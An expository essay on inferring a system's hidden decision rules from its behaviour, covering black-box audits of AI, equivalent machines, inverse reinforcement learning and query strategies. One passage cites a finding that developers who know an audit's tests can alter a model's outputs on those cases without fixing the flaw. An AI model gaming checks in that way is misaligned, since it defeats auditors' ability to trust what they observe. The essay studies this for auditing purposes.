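# Inferring a system's hidden decision rules from its inputs and outputs

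## What a hidden decision rule is and what an observer can see

A decision rule specifies which factors a system considers and how it combines them to turn an input into an output. A spam filter has one, as does a bank's credit model. To the people affected by its outputs, such a system is often a black box, meaning that they can see what output it gives for a given input but not how it works inside. They can still try to infer the rule by varying the inputs and watching how the outputs change. Engineers have done this with sealed circuits and psychologists with rats in mazes. Auditors, meaning people or programs that examine a system to find out how it decides, now do it with AI models.

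Suppose a loan screener is a program that reads twenty yes/no answers about an applicant and returns "approve" or "refuse". It approves everyone who has a regular income and either a clean payment record for the past year or a guarantor. The other seventeen answers make no difference. An outsider doesn't know this rule and sees only a form with twenty boxes and a verdict.

### Three things that "the rule" can mean

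Someone who asks for the screener's rule may want the full table of inputs and outputs. With twenty yes/no questions, the table has 2^20 = 1,048,576 lines, one for each possible set of answers, and each line has one verdict. Income, payment record and guarantor can combine in eight ways, each covering 131,072 lines. Three of the eight combinations pass, so the verdict is "approve" on 393,216 lines and "refuse" on the other 655,360.

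The criteria fit in one sentence about income, payment record and guarantor. That sentence determines all of the million or so verdicts, and it is the actual decision rule.

The mechanism is the process that turns the twenty answers into a verdict. The program might check for an income first and look at the other two answers only if it finds one. It might give two points for an income, one for a clean record and one for a guarantor, and approve at three points. Or it might look up each applicant in a stored file of 1,048,576 lines, one for each possible set of answers. All three mechanisms give the same verdict for every applicant, so nobody at the counter could tell which one the program uses.

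Real systems show the same gap between criteria and mechanism. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), by the AI company Anthropic, describes how its language model Claude, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, adds 36 and 59 without writing out the steps. One path through the model computes a rough approximation of the answer, another computes the last digit exactly, and the two combine to give 95. A model that had memorised a table of sums, or that followed the longhand method children learn at school, would meet the same criterion, addition, and give the same output for this sum. Only examining the model's internal states could distinguish the three mechanisms, and Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the total computation, even on short and simple prompts.

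### How many rules there could be

An observer who assumes nothing about the screener has to allow for every possible table. Each of the 1,048,576 lines can read "approve" or "refuse" whatever the other lines read, which makes 2^1,048,576 possible rules, a number with 315,653 digits. (This counts two rules as one if they agree on every applicant, since no output could ever distinguish them.)

Each verdict from the screener reveals one line of its rule. Half of the rules still possible have "approve" on that line and half have "refuse", so each verdict only halves the number of possible rules. After verdicts on n different applicants, 2^(1,048,576 − n) rules remain. A million such verdicts would leave 2^48,576 rules, a number with 14,623 digits.

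Halving the number of possible rules also doesn't help an observer predict the verdict on a new applicant, if the observer gives equal weight to every rule that fits the verdicts so far. Exactly half of those rules approve any given new applicant, so even after a million verdicts the observer's prediction is no better than a coin toss.

The task becomes manageable if the observer can assume that the true rule comes from a smaller family. Suppose the observer knows that the screener uses at most three of the twenty answers, in any way. There are 1,140 ways to pick three answers, and for each there are 218 rules that depend on all three. Adding the few rules that use two answers, one or none brings the total to 250,462. Eighteen queries would then be enough to identify the rule, if each one halved the number of remaining candidates. The observer may not be able to find queries that split the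 candidates so evenly, and would also need some way of knowing that the screener uses at most three answers. But almost everything an observer can conclude about unseen cases depends on some assumption of this kind.

### What an observer can see

The least helpful evidence is a record of past applicants, their answers and the verdicts, because the observer cannot choose the inputs. If every past applicant with a regular income also had a bank account, and nobody without a regular income did, more records of the same sort will not show which of the two answers the screener uses.

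Query access removes that obstacle. A query is an input that an observer gives the system to see its output, and query access is permission only to choose inputs and see outputs. The observer can submit a form for an invented applicant with an income and no bank account, note the verdict, and resubmit the form with only the bank account answer changed. If the verdict stays the same, the bank account made no difference for that applicant, though it might for another.

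*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that an auditor can easily query an AI system repeatedly, but has no comparable way to put case after case to the people who make a firm's hiring decisions when discrimination is suspected. The paper argues that auditors should get at least query access, because even this weakest form of access to a trained model gives concrete evidence about the particular system under audit. It also calls the results "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice. That seems too strong, since it holds only if the auditor's queries reach the same system, and get the same treatment, as everyone else's.

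One reason for doubt is that developers with information about the tests can change a model's outputs on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw, as *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) notes. The paper also describes three kinds of access beyond queries. Grey-box access gives some limited internal information. For example, the loan screener might return a score of 0.51 along with the word "approve", and the observer would learn that this applicant only just passed. White-box access opens up the whole system, including its internal numbers, the intermediate states that lead to an output, and the ability to train it further. Outside-the-box access covers the surroundings, such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. Casper and colleagues put source code in the outside-the-box group, while *From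 Transparency to Accountability and Back* counts it as part of white-box access. The broader sense of white-box access is more convenient for asking how a system decides, so here the term means access to code, weights or internal states.

An AI product often consists of several parts, such as a model and a filter that blocks certain inputs before they reach it. Casper and colleagues observe that an auditor who can only send queries cannot study these parts separately. If a program in front of the loan screener rejects every form with a foreign address, the observer will recover the combined rule of the two programs and may wrongly attribute the address criterion to the screener.

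### From Ashby's sealed box to neural networks

The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby wrote the classic treatment of this problem in 1956, in a chapter of his textbook on cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He took the problem from electrical engineering. An engineer is given a sealed box. He can apply any voltage he likes to its input terminals and observe what he can at its output terminals, and he has to deduce what he can about the contents. The problem sometimes arose in practice, as when a secret, sealed bomb-sight went wrong and somebody had to decide without opening it whether it was worth sending back for repair.

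Ashby's procedure begins with a long, chronological record of inputs and outputs. He argued that everything the observer can ever learn about the box comes from rearranging this record. The observer sorts the entries by the input and the state the box was in, and checks whether the same combination always leads to the same next state. It may not, as when a screener approves a form on Monday and refuses an identical one on Tuesday. Ashby thought the observer could then look for a missed input, as a chemist may find that an erratic reaction becomes regular once he allows for traces of chloride. Or the observer could give up on exact prediction and look for regularity in the averages.

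He added two warnings. First, studying some boxes changes them permanently. An enemy mine explodes, and an animal that has learned something cannot return to the state it was in before. Second, even a complete account of a box's behaviour leaves open many possible wirings inside it.

Five years later the mathematician Norbert Wiener contrasted the black box with the white box, a system built to a known plan. That division suited most machines of his day. Neural networks, the programs behind most current AI, don't fit either category well, because their makers can inspect every part but never planned how the parts would produce decisions.

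The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how neural networks learn to perform tasks. A neural network passes data through layers of connected units called neurons, which are loosely modelled on brain cells. Each connection has a strength, expressed as a number called its weight, and the weights determine what the network computes. During training, the network works through examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve performance when the network makes mistakes. The developers choose the layout, the examples and the measure of success, but they do not write the instructions for the task.

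Suppose the loan screener is a neural network with twenty inputs, fifty neurons in a middle layer and one output neuron, which gives 20 × 50 + 50 = 1,050 weights. Each middle neuron multiplies the twenty answers (1 for yes, 0 for no) by its twenty weights, adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the total. The output neuron does the same with the fifty numbers it receives, and the program approves the applicant if the final total is high enough. During training, an algorithm goes through old loan files and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error wherever the program's decision differs from the one in the file. After enough rounds, most of its decisions match the files. The owner can print out all 1,050 weights but can't read a criterion for approval from any single one.

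The difficulty is far greater at the size of a commercial language model. Claude performs billions of computations for each word it writes, and Anthropic says the strategies encoded in them "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers". The public usually has less information than the developers. Some companies let anyone download their models' weights, which gives outsiders white-box access. Others keep the weights private and let customers send inputs over the internet, which amounts to query access.

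It is sometimes possible to know a network's rule in advance or recover it from the weights. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) describes work by Takehi and colleagues in which a frontier model, one of the most capable AI systems available, used a small network's raw weights to identify what the network had learned to do. The same model also wrote small networks for simple video games and for Go on a 9 × 9 board directly from the rules of the game. However, these networks are tiny, and naming a network's task falls well short of stating the criteria by which it decides.

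### Why people want the criteria

For some purposes, a program that copies most of the screener's verdicts is enough. A broker who only wants to know which clients to send to this bank, for example, doesn't need to know why the screener gives those verdicts.

The imitation becomes less useful when circumstances change. Suppose the bank stops accepting guarantors. Someone who knows the criteria can immediately tell that every applicant with a missed payment in the past year will now fail. Past verdicts don't provide that answer in a usable form, and a program fitted to them may have had no examples of the new situation.

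People who want to contest a decision need the criteria too, and European law now gives them a claim to something close to that. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing insufficient. The case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). According to the court's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the customer must receive a description of the "procedure and principles actually applied" that lets her understand which of her data were used in the decision and how. The algorithm itself is not enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible enough to count as an explanation. The court suggested that it could help to tell her how far different data about her would have led to a different result. For the loan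 screener, the criteria might meet this standard, perhaps along with a few lines of the table close to the applicant's own, but a copy of the mechanism would not.

The case also shows why an outsider might want to check a stated rule against behaviour. Dun & Bradstreet gave the customer information indicating very good credit standing, but the actual profiling had treated her as a bad risk. According to Mondaq's legal commentary *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, the court held that the explanation owed to her covers this discrepancy.

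American credit law, under Regulation B, also requires a lender that turns down an applicant to give specific reasons that accurately describe the "factors actually considered or scored". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency concerned with consumer lending, explains that knowing the reasons helps applicants improve their credit standing or have mistakes corrected.

The system itself can also be faulty. Suppose a programmer reverses the guarantor answer, so that the program reads "yes" as "no". The screener now gives the wrong verdict to every applicant who has an income and a missed payment, which is 262,144 of the possible applicants. An owner who relies on individual complaints could correct these verdicts one at a time and never finish. Once the owner sees that the program counts a guarantor against applicants, one change to the code corrects them all. The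 neural version has no line of code that can be changed this way, so the owner would have to retrain the network on better examples or find out which of its 1,050 weights cause the fault.

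## When different rules produce the same behaviour

A rule is identifiable if the available evidence singles it out from all its rivals. An observer who can submit every possible form can identify the loan screener's criteria, but not its mechanism. An observer who has seen only some of the forms may not be able to identify even the criteria, since rules that give the same results on those forms may differ on the rest. Identification is also harder when a system pursues a goal, because its actions depend on both the goal and how it expects the world to respond, and many combinations of the two lead to the same actions.

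### Machines that no experiment can distinguish

Suppose a lamp has one button that turns it on if it is off and off if it is on. The lamp might contain a switch with two positions, or a wheel with four positions that moves on by one at each press and lights the bulb at the second and fourth. Both mechanisms respond to presses in the same way, so no number of presses would reveal which one the lamp contains.

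The American mathematician Edward F. Moore proved the general result in his 1956 paper *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines*. His machines have a finite number of internal states. Each input moves the machine to another state or leaves it where it is, and the output depends only on the current state. Moore proved that if inputs can take a machine from any state to any other, then exactly one smallest machine, apart from the names of its states, behaves the same way. For both lamps, this smallest machine is the switch with two positions. Experiments can lead an observer to it, but they can't show whether the real lamp has spare positions. Different rules can also produce the same behaviour in trained systems. Neural networks can learn to add numbers in two different ways, and even a network's weights can support more than one account of which parts produce its behaviour.

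Psychologists ran into this problem in the 1970s, when they argued about mental images. Some held that people who imagine a scene store something like a picture, while others held that they store propositions, abstract statements about what the scene contains. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behavioural experiments could not settle the dispute.

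His argument divides any theory of the mind into three kinds of process. An encoding process E turns a stimulus into an internal representation, a transformation T turns one representation into another, and a decoding process D turns a representation into a response. Suppose the picture theory is correct. Suppose also that a translation f turns each mental picture into a list of propositions, never the same list for two different pictures, and that an inverse translation f⁻¹ turns the list back into the picture. A rival theory that stores only lists can then match the picture theory step by step:

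- It encodes a stimulus S as f(E(S)).
- Where the picture theory applies T, the rival applies f∘T∘f⁻¹. It translates the list into a picture, transforms the picture and translates the result back.
- To respond, it applies D∘f⁻¹.

The two theories predict the same response to every stimulus. They also predict the same reaction times if each of the rival's steps can take the same time as the step it imitates. Anderson conceded that better knowledge of the brain might rule out the speeds this requires.

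His worked example is an experiment in which people see a tilted letter, such as R, and say whether it is normal or a mirror image. In the picture theory, the mind stores the letter as a grid of filled and empty squares, rotates it a little at a time until it is upright, and compares it with a stored R. In the rival theory, the mind stores a list of strokes with their lengths and angles, plus a number for the tilt of the whole letter. It changes that number a little at a time until the letter counts as upright, then compares the list with a stored list for R. Both theories predict that a letter tilted by 120 degrees takes twice as many steps as one tilted by 60. The rival theory avoids the clumsy double translation in the general proof because it doesn't rebuild the picture at each step.

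Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem does not support Anderson's conclusions. He argued, among other things, that Anderson was wrong to assume an invertible function between the states of the competing theories. If the mental picture records the thickness of each stroke and the list omits it, then two pictures that differ only in thickness share one list, so no inverse exists, and an experiment about thickness could decide between the theories. Anderson himself stated invertibility as a condition, so his proof does not rule out every experiment that could count against a propositional theory. But a propositional theorist whose theory fails such a test can add thickness to the list, and the two theories then explain the result equally well.

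### Rules that agree only on the cases seen

Moore also proved that no experiment can identify a machine from among all possible machines. However long the experiment, some other machine would have produced the same record and would behave differently later. For example, a lamp could contain a counter that jams the switch after the five-thousandth press, and anyone who stopped testing before then would not detect it.

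If the observer knows a limit on the machine's size, a finite number of observations can be enough to predict its future behaviour. Suppose the observer knows that the lamp has at most 1,000 internal states, and sees it alternate correctly for 1,000 presses. Counting its starting state, the lamp has been in a sequence of 1,001 states, so it must have been in at least one of them twice. From there it can only repeat the same loop, which the observer has already seen in full, so it will keep alternating. The observer has to learn the limit of 1,000 states some other way, because no number of presses could establish it.

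The untested cases often matter most with AI systems, because people want to know what a system will do in a new setting. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* how much an observer can conclude about this from behaviour in a familiar setting. They assume that the AI acts as if it had a world model, an internal account of what causes what, and that it takes the decision with the best expected outcome according to that model. They also assume the model is right about the effects of every decision in the familiar setting. The observer sees the decisions and their outcomes but not the model.

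Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. The outcome, Y, is 1 if the patient does well and 0 otherwise. It depends on the treatment and on blood pressure, Z, which is also 0 or 1. Patients come in five equally common types, which the observer can't see. The table shows what two possible world models, here called A and B, imply for each type. Each pair gives the outcome under treatment 0, then under treatment 1.

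| Patient type | Usual Z | Usual outcome, both models | Outcome with Z set to 1, model A | Outcome with Z set to 1, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.8 / 0.4 |

In the usual setting, the two models make the same predictions, so an AI with either one prescribes treatment 1. Suppose the hospital then gives every patient a second drug that sets Z to 1. An AI with model A still prescribes treatment 1, but an AI with model B switches to treatment 0. More records from the usual setting would not help tell the models apart. Those records show how patients of types 1 and 4 do when Z is 1, but Z is never 1 for patients of types 2, 3 and 5, so the models can predict different outcomes for them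 when Z is 1 and still fit the records.

The observer can still set limits on how much better one treatment is than the other. If treatment 1 does as badly as the records allow, only types 1 and 4 do well on it, and its average is 0.4. If treatment 0 also does as well as the records allow, it fails only type 1, and its average is 0.8. The expected advantage of treatment 1 is then 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. In the opposite case, treatment 0 averages 0.2 and treatment 1 averages 1.0, so the expected advantage of treatment 0 is −0.8. Both worst cases are negative, so the observer can't rule out either choice.

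Theorem 1 of Bellot and colleagues turns this comparison into a general test. An observer can rule out a decision d′ if and only if some other decision d would beat it even when d does as badly, and d′ as well, as the records allow. For a yes/no outcome, and an AI that knows nothing about the individual patient, the condition is

P_d(z, Y = 1) + P_d′(z, Y = 0) − 1 > 0

The first term is the probability that, in the familiar setting, a patient has the value z that the intervention will impose and does well under d. The second is the probability that a patient has that value and does badly under d′. For the two treatments, the left side is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4 in one order and 0.2 + 0 − 1 = −0.8 in the other. Only 40% of patients have Z = 1 without the drug, so the two probabilities can add up to at most 0.8, and the test could not have succeeded whatever the treatments did.

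The full theorem also covers an AI that sees some context c, such as the patient's age, before it decides. For each decision d, let p_d be how often, in the familiar setting, context c and the value z occur together, let m_d be the average outcome in those cases, and let q_d be how often Z has some value other than z. The condition is then

m_d · p_d / (p_d + q_d) > (m_d′ · p_d′ + q_d′) / (p_d′ + q_d′)

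The left side is the worst case for d, and the right side is the best case for d′. If no pair of decisions passes the test, there are always two world models that fit the records but support opposite decisions.

These limits assume a competent AI, plentiful records and an observer who knows what the AI is trying to maximise. Weaker assumptions widen them. If the AI's picture of the familiar setting may be slightly wrong (by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of the distance between probabilities), the worst cases fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to about −0.55 and −0.88. If the AI knows that something has changed the way blood pressure behaves, but not what, both worst cases fall to −1, and the records provide no information about its choice. The same happens if the AI pursues a goal of its own and the observer doesn't know how that goal relates to Y.

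### Goals and beliefs behind the same acts

A woman who leaves the house with an umbrella may expect rain and want to stay dry, or expect sun and want shade. An observer who knows what she expects can infer what she wants, and vice versa, but the umbrella alone isn't enough to infer either.

Computer scientists met this problem when they tried to infer rewards from behaviour. In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a numerical reward for its actions and learns a policy, which specifies what to do in each situation, to collect as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the policy and tries to recover the reward. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) described all the rewards that would make a given policy the best one, and found that there were many. They always include constant rewards, which make every policy equally good.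 Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin, but this may not be the agent's actual reward.

Ng and Russell assumed that the agent behaves optimally. People often don't, and allowing for their mistakes makes the problem worse. A chess player who keeps losing may want to win but be bad at chess, or may be good at it and losing on purpose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a pair (p, R). R is a reward function, and p is a "planner" that turns the reward into a policy and includes the person's biases and mistakes. They show that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. So even knowing exactly what someone would do in every situation doesn't rule out any reward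 function.

Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by preferring the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and show that this preference doesn't help. Applying a pair's planner to its reward yields the policy, and the instruction to do so is short. No pair that fits can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself. Three absurd pairs come close to that minimum:

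- The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner ignores it and always produces the observed policy.
- The reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action that pays most at that moment.
- The reward is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action that pays least.

A few lines of code turn the policy into any of these, so a search for the simplest explanation will rank them among the best. The sensible explanation also has an opposite that is almost as simple, because it adds only two minus signs. If (p, R) fits, then so does (−p, −R), in which the person wants the reverse and the planner treats every reward as its reverse. For example, the moves of a chess player who wants to win also fit a player who wants to lose but whose planner treats losing as winning.

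The proof depends on a programming language that can express these operations briefly. Someone could design a language in which the correct pair is a single character, but only if they already knew which pair was correct.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that sensible pairs are more complex than the absurd ones, because a sensible pair has to include the size of each bias. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is mostly qualitative, and there is a reasonable objection to it. A commenter on Armstrong's later blog post, *Learning human preferences*, pointed out that hockey teams switch sides at the start of the second period. A description that separates the team's goal from its way of playing can easily account for the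 switch, so the sensible division may also be the short one. This objection doesn't affect the part of the argument that was proved, because an absurd pair can put the same short description, including the goal, inside the planner and set the reward to zero.

These theorems allow for every conceivable explanation. An observer who has only a short list of candidates may do much better. Starace and Soule (2026) measured how much better in one case in *Behavioral Inference at Scale*. They had a language model, Llama 3.1-8B, play characters in a grid world full of encounters. Each character had one of four motivations (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) and one of nine "belief systems", which made 36 possible profiles. The belief systems were moral outlooks from the game Dungeons & Dragons, such as Lawful Good and Chaotic Evil, so they were closer to values than to beliefs about facts. The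 researchers then trained neural networks on records of 7,232 games to guess the character's profile, and tested them on 1,559 other games.

The networks identified the motivation 98–100% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. They did far worse on belief systems, where guessing would give 11%. An older type of network reached about 24%, and a transformer, the design behind most current language models, reached 34.0%. The transformer recognised Chaotic Evil characters 59.4% of the time but Lawful Neutral ones only 23.2%, and it tended to label ambiguous characters True Neutral.

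The gap is partly due to the study's design. The motivations correspond to things that are easy to count in a grid world, such as resources collected or actions taken. A moral outlook shows only in how a character treats others, and a character may help a stranger out of kindness or because it expects a favour in return. The model also did not always act out the assigned outlook. When a warden offered one Chaotic Evil character power over helpless prisoners, the character reported the abuse to higher authorities. Starace and Soule think that the underlying model's safety training probably explains such behaviour. In these cases the assigned outlook has little influence on what the character does, so the classifier has little evidence from which to infer it. The 34% figure therefore reflects both outlooks that lead to the same act and outlooks that the model failed to play. It also applies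 to only one model and one game, and performance fell when other language models played the characters.

### Whether the difference matters

Anderson had some sympathy with the objection that differences between rules don't matter if the rules produce identical behaviour. He leaned towards building one model that accounts for the data, without trying to distinguish it from every possible equivalent. He pointed out that such a model can still fail a test, and that if it does, all its equivalents fail too.

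The objection seems right for someone who only switches the lamp on and off, but it is less convincing for someone who has to repair or alter the system. A worn fourth position on the wheel makes the lamp fail at every fourth press, and no fault in a two-position switch produces that pattern. If the bank stops accepting guarantors, the owner of a screener that adds up points has to change one number, while the owner of one that looks up a stored file has to correct 131,072 lines.

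A difference in goals can matter even if nobody alters the system, because people act on the goals they infer. A tutor who concludes that the chess player wants to lose will teach the player to lose faster. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever a helper does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes the helper's shortfall at least half the worst possible shortfall.

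Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give a related reason, taken from the economist Robert Lucas. People adapt their behaviour when a government changes its policy, so a model that only reproduces their old behaviour is likely to fail after the change. To predict how people will behave under the new policy, the government needs to know what they want.

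By one common definition, a decision is fair to someone if the expected outcome would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. Bellot and colleagues show that an observer can infer almost nothing from an AI's behaviour in a familiar setting about whether the AI believes its decisions are fair in this sense. If the average outcome for people like this one is 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, the AI might expect a change of group to alter the outcome by anywhere from −0.7 to +0.3. The range always includes zero, so the observer can never prove from such records that the AI knowingly treats someone unfairly. The observer also can't show that the difference is small.

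### Assumptions that narrow the choice

An observer who can't learn more from the behaviour has to add assumptions. Cao and colleagues show what is enough to recover an agent's rewards. They assume the agent is noisily optimal, meaning it usually takes the best action but sometimes takes others, and takes worse ones less often. If an agent always takes the best action, an observer can learn only which action is best, but noisy choices also show how much better it is. With the noise level set to 1, an agent that goes to the kitchen 73% of the time and the bedroom 27% of the time values the kitchen ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1 unit, more than the bedroom.

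That still doesn't determine the reward, because the agent may be rewarded for being in the kitchen or for what it can do from there later. With n situations and k actions in each, the reward function consists of n × k numbers, and the policy determines only n × (k − 1) of them. For 20 situations and four actions, 20 of the 80 numbers remain free.

A second agent with the same rewards but less concern for the future can help distinguish the two explanations. If the second agent cares only about the present and visits both rooms equally often, then the first agent must favour the kitchen because of what comes later. Cao and colleagues prove that observing agents with two different degrees of concern for the future, or in two environments, identifies the rewards up to a constant, as long as the two cases differ enough. But the observer has to know in advance how noisy each agent is and how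 much it cares about the future. Those facts are part of the planner, which Armstrong and Mindermann say no one can recover from behaviour alone.

The medical AI becomes more predictable in a similar way. If the observer also has records from a hospital where every patient already takes the second drug, and the AI's world model is right about that hospital too, then models A and B can't both fit. Knowledge about causes also narrows the range of possible choices. For instance, an observer may know that some measured variable accounts for all of the statistical link between blood pressure and outcome that isn't due to the effect of blood pressure itself.

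Armstrong and Mindermann think that inferring human goals also requires "normative assumptions" about what people tend to want and what counts as a mistake. People often agree when they judge each other's motives, which suggests that they share such assumptions. *Learning human preferences* gives some examples: preferences change more slowly than beliefs, and a red face and shouting are signs of anger. It also argues that these assumptions would still be necessary with access to a system's code. The code shows which parts pass information to which, but somebody still has to decide which part to call a belief and which to call a preference.

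A wrong assumption can be worse than none, because more evidence may only make the observer surer of the wrong answer. An observer who assumes that a chess player is skilled will become more convinced with every lost game that the player wants to lose.

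## Choosing which inputs to try

An observer who can query the system can resolve some of these ambiguities by choosing inputs for which the candidate rules give different outputs. Depending on the kind of rule the loan screener uses, recovering it might take twenty-one forms or more than a million.

### Lists of required answers

Suppose the screener's rule is a list of required answers, such as "regular income, no bankruptcy, permanent address", and the program approves anyone who gives them all. The observer knows that the rule is a list of this kind but not which answers are on it.

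The observer can then start from one approved form and change one answer at a time, recording the result and restoring the answer before changing the next. If the screener rejects the form without the permanent address, the address is on the list; otherwise it isn't. After twenty changes the observer knows the whole list, whether it has three entries or fifteen.

Finding an approved form can be much harder. If the list specifies all twenty answers, some of them "yes" and some "no", the screener approves exactly one form out of 1,048,576. Each refusal then rules out only the list that matches the refused form. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, proved that with n questions, any strategy may need 2^n − 1 queries in the worst case. For the screener, that is 1,048,575 queries, or about twelve days at one form a second. Her proof uses an imaginary opponent who hasn't chosen a list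 beforehand and refuses every form while more than one list remains possible. Those refusals always fit at least one list, so an unlucky observer could get the same refusals from a program whose list was fixed from the start.

A shorter list of requirements is easier to satisfy by chance. A form filled in at random meets all k requirements with probability 1/2^k, so the observer needs about 8 forms on average for a list of three and about 1,024 for a list of ten. The observer can skip this search if a customer who has already received a loan shares a copy of their form. And if the observer knows that every required answer is a "yes", a form with all twenty questions answered "yes" will pass on the first try.

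### Numerical cut-offs

Suppose the form also asks for monthly income, and the screener refuses anyone below a minimum. The minimum is a multiple of €10 between €10 and €10,000, which leaves 1,000 possibilities. The observer takes an applicant who meets every other requirement and enters an income of €5,000. Either verdict rules out 500 possibilities. The observer tries €2,500 next if the screener approves, or €7,500 if it refuses. The number of possibilities falls from 1,000 to 500, 250, 125, 63, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so ten forms are enough.

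No strategy can guarantee finding the right minimum among 1,000 in nine tries, because nine verdicts can come out in only 512 ways. In *Formalized Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning*, Wissmann (2026) proved similar limits in Agda, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. In his version, one player thinks of a whole number and answers each guess with "correct", "too high" or "too low". The guesser, who doesn't need to know an upper limit, roughly doubles the guess until it is too high and then repeatedly halves the remaining range. This finds any number n in at most 3 + 2⌊log₂ n⌋ guesses (the brackets mean rounding down), so 1,000 takes at most 21 guesses.

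Halving depends on the assumption that there is a single cut-off. Sometimes the answers expose a wrong assumption. Wissmann gives the example of weighing an object on a balance with 100-gram weights. If seven weights are too light and eight are too heavy, no whole number is left, so the object doesn't weigh a multiple of 100 grams. But the answers may also never conflict with a wrong assumption. Suppose the minimum income is €2,000, but a programming mistake makes the screener also refuse incomes between €7,000 and €7,500. The observer gets an approval at €5,000, never tries a higher income, and reports a minimum of €2,000 without any sign that something is wrong.

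### Answers that matter only in combination

Suppose another bank approves anyone with a high income or a guarantor, and the observer starts with an applicant who has both. If the observer lowers only the income, the bank still approves because of the guarantor, and if the observer removes only the guarantor, the bank still approves because of the income. An observer who rules out every factor that had no effect when changed alone will conclude that the bank ignores both.

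| | Guarantor | No guarantor |
|---|---|---|
| High income | approve | approve |
| Low income | approve | refuse |

Changing one factor at a time covered only three of the four combinations and missed the one that the bank refuses. A factorial design avoids this by including every combination of the chosen factors. Here that takes four applications, which show that income affects the bank's decision only when the applicant has no guarantor. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on another.

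*Articles and Reports by George E.P. Box* describes industry's costly failure to notice an interaction between two factors. The life of a ball bearing increased fivefold when engineers increased both the heat treatment of the inner ring and how closely the curve of the outer ring follows the balls. Manufacturers had made such bearings for decades. Box, a statistician, thought it likely that they had missed the improvement because most engineers changed one factor at a time, a practice that the statistician R. A. Fisher had made obsolete 65 years earlier by inventing modern experimental design.

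Each yes/no factor doubles the number of combinations, so a full factorial design for all twenty answers requires the whole table of 1,048,576 forms. Engineers therefore often run only a carefully chosen part of the full design. For ten factors with two settings each, Chemical Processing's *Scientific Method* lists 20 runs to screen for factors that have an effect of their own, 56 for a more detailed design and 1,024 for every combination. If factors interact only in pairs, there are also 56 quantities to estimate: one overall average, ten separate effects and 45 pair interactions. By the same count, twenty answers would need at least 211 forms.

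These savings depend on larger combinations of inputs having little effect. That assumption may be reasonable for the yield of a chemical process, but it is riskier for a yes/no rule. In the original loan screener, whether a guarantor matters depends on both the payment record and the income, which is already a combination of three inputs.

An observer who knows that the screener uses at most three answers can handle such combinations with random forms. Any two different rules of this kind disagree on at least one form in eight, so the probability that a given wrong rule matches the screener's decisions on q random forms is at most (7/8)^q. With 250,461 wrong rules, the chance that any of them still fits after 116 random forms is below 5%. A computer can quickly check all the rules. Perfect halving would take only 18 forms, but the observer would have to work out which forms split the remaining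 rules evenly.

Changing one answer at a time still lets the observer know which answer caused a change in the verdict. Angluin's method keeps that advantage and avoids the mistake with the guarantor. The observer leaves an answer off if the screener still approves without it. Starting from twenty yeses, the observer removes the income, gets a refusal, and restores the income. The screener still approves without the clean payment record, so that stays off. Removing the guarantor now causes a refusal, because the clean record is no longer there to make up for it, so the observer restores the guarantor. Removing the other seventeen answers has no effect. After twenty removals, the observer has found one combination that is enough for approval, an income and a guarantor.

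The screener has a second route, through an income and a clean record. To find it, the observer needs an approved form that the first route doesn't explain, and can then strip that form in the same way. Angluin proved that for a rule with m routes and n questions, in which no route requires a "no", finding all the routes takes at most m × n test forms, or 40 for the screener. It also takes up to m + 1 checks of the whole guess, and each check must produce a form that the guess gets wrong, if one exists.

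### Testing a guess

People are often bad at looking for inputs that could prove their guess wrong. The psychologist Wason reported an experiment with 29 young adults in *On the Failure to Eliminate Hypotheses in a Conceptual Task* (1960). He told them that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a rule he had in mind. They proposed other sets of three numbers, and he told them whether each set fitted. They announced the rule when they thought they knew it, and could continue if they were wrong.

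In Wason's experiment, the rule was any three numbers in ascending order. Someone who suspects "even numbers that go up by two" may try 8-10-12 and 20-22-24, learn that both fit the rule, and become more confident. Trying 1-2-3 would expose the mistake, because it fits the rule but not the guess. Only six people reached the right rule without announcing a wrong one first. Thirteen reached one wrong conclusion, nine reached two or more, and one reached no conclusion. Wason wrote that the nine were unable or unwilling to test their hypotheses.

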